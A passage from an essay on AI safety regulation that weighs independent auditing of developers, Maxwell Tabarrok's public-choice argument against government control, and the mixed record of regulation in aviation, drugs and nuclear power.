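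Copying the Gujarat system wouldn't be simple. A second engineer can remeasure a factory's emissions and compare them with the legal limit. AI developers write their own frameworks, often without numerical limits, so two honest auditors could disagree. Random assignment would also offer little protection if only three firms were qualified to audit a frontier developer, because the developer could try to win over all three.

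Paying evaluators centrally would be easier to arrange. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of developers. Illinois already plans to collect administrative fees from developers and could add the cost of audits to those fees.

Industries have defeated this reform before. Banks choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, which contributed to the inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to create a board that would assign the agencies instead. The final law replaced this plan with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never created an assignment system. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, adopted random assignment for the whole state in 2015.

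### The case against government control

Some economists draw the opposite conclusion from officials' bad incentives. Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) that government involvement would probably make AI more dangerous. He relies on public choice theory, which assumes that officials pursue their own interests, as company managers do.

He begins by claiming that governments don't maximise the public's welfare, and few political scientists would disagree. He then argues that politicians neglect benefits that are distant or spread across the world, and favour small organised groups. The evidence on voters and disaster prevention supports him. But he thought that no government would seriously consider rules against AI systems acting on their own against human interests. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws that address a developer's loss of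 control over a model, even if some of the duties are weak.

Tabarrok's next premise is that governments want powerful AI for themselves, especially for their armed forces, and will advance its development. The Illinois act gives this some support by excluding the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The premise is a good argument against putting frontier development under government control, but a much weaker one against audits or liability. Those measures don't give a government any models, and armies can buy AI whether or not a safety law exists.

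He also points to nuclear technology, where governments built tens of thousands of warheads while regulating civilian power so heavily that it became expensive and rare. He concludes that people who worry about AI should not want more government control over it.

The conclusion needs one more premise, that companies would do better if governments left them alone. The economist Harold Demsetz, whom many critics of regulation admire, warned in *Information and Efficiency* (1969) against rejecting a real institution because it falls short of an ideal one. He was criticizing people who compared real markets with perfect governments, but his warning applies equally to comparing real governments with perfect markets. A developer that can lose at most $200 billion has too little reason to prevent $2 trillion in damage, however badly officials behave. Competition may also push it to release models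 before testing them properly. Tabarrok could reply that a bad regulator might fail to fix these problems and add new ones, which is possible but depends on the regulator.

Safety regulation in other dangerous industries has a mixed record. No US passenger airline had a major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. Regulation probably helped, although airlines also knew that passengers avoid carriers that crash. Yet the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

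Drug regulators kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies. But Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) estimated that the stricter 1962 law more than halved the number of new drugs without noticeably reducing the share that didn't work. Nuclear regulators have prevented any American accident on the scale of Chernobyl, but they have also helped make reactors so expensive that utilities burned more coal. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson's *Electricity Generation and Health* (2007) estimated that coal kills hundreds of times more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity.

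The drug and nuclear examples mostly show regulators being too cautious. If AI regulators made the same mistake, people would lose some of the technology's benefits, perhaps including new medicines. Anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely should worry a great deal about this loss. Those who think a catastrophe is fairly likely could accept it, but should worry more about regulators who copy what the Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing.

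Critics of central regulators have also proposed using private ones. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes letting developers choose among government-approved private regulators in exchange for protection from lawsuits, much like the first version of SB 813. Competition might make these regulators quicker and more expert than a government agency. But they would compete for the developers' business, just as Gujarat's auditors, before the experiment, competed for the business of the factories they audited.
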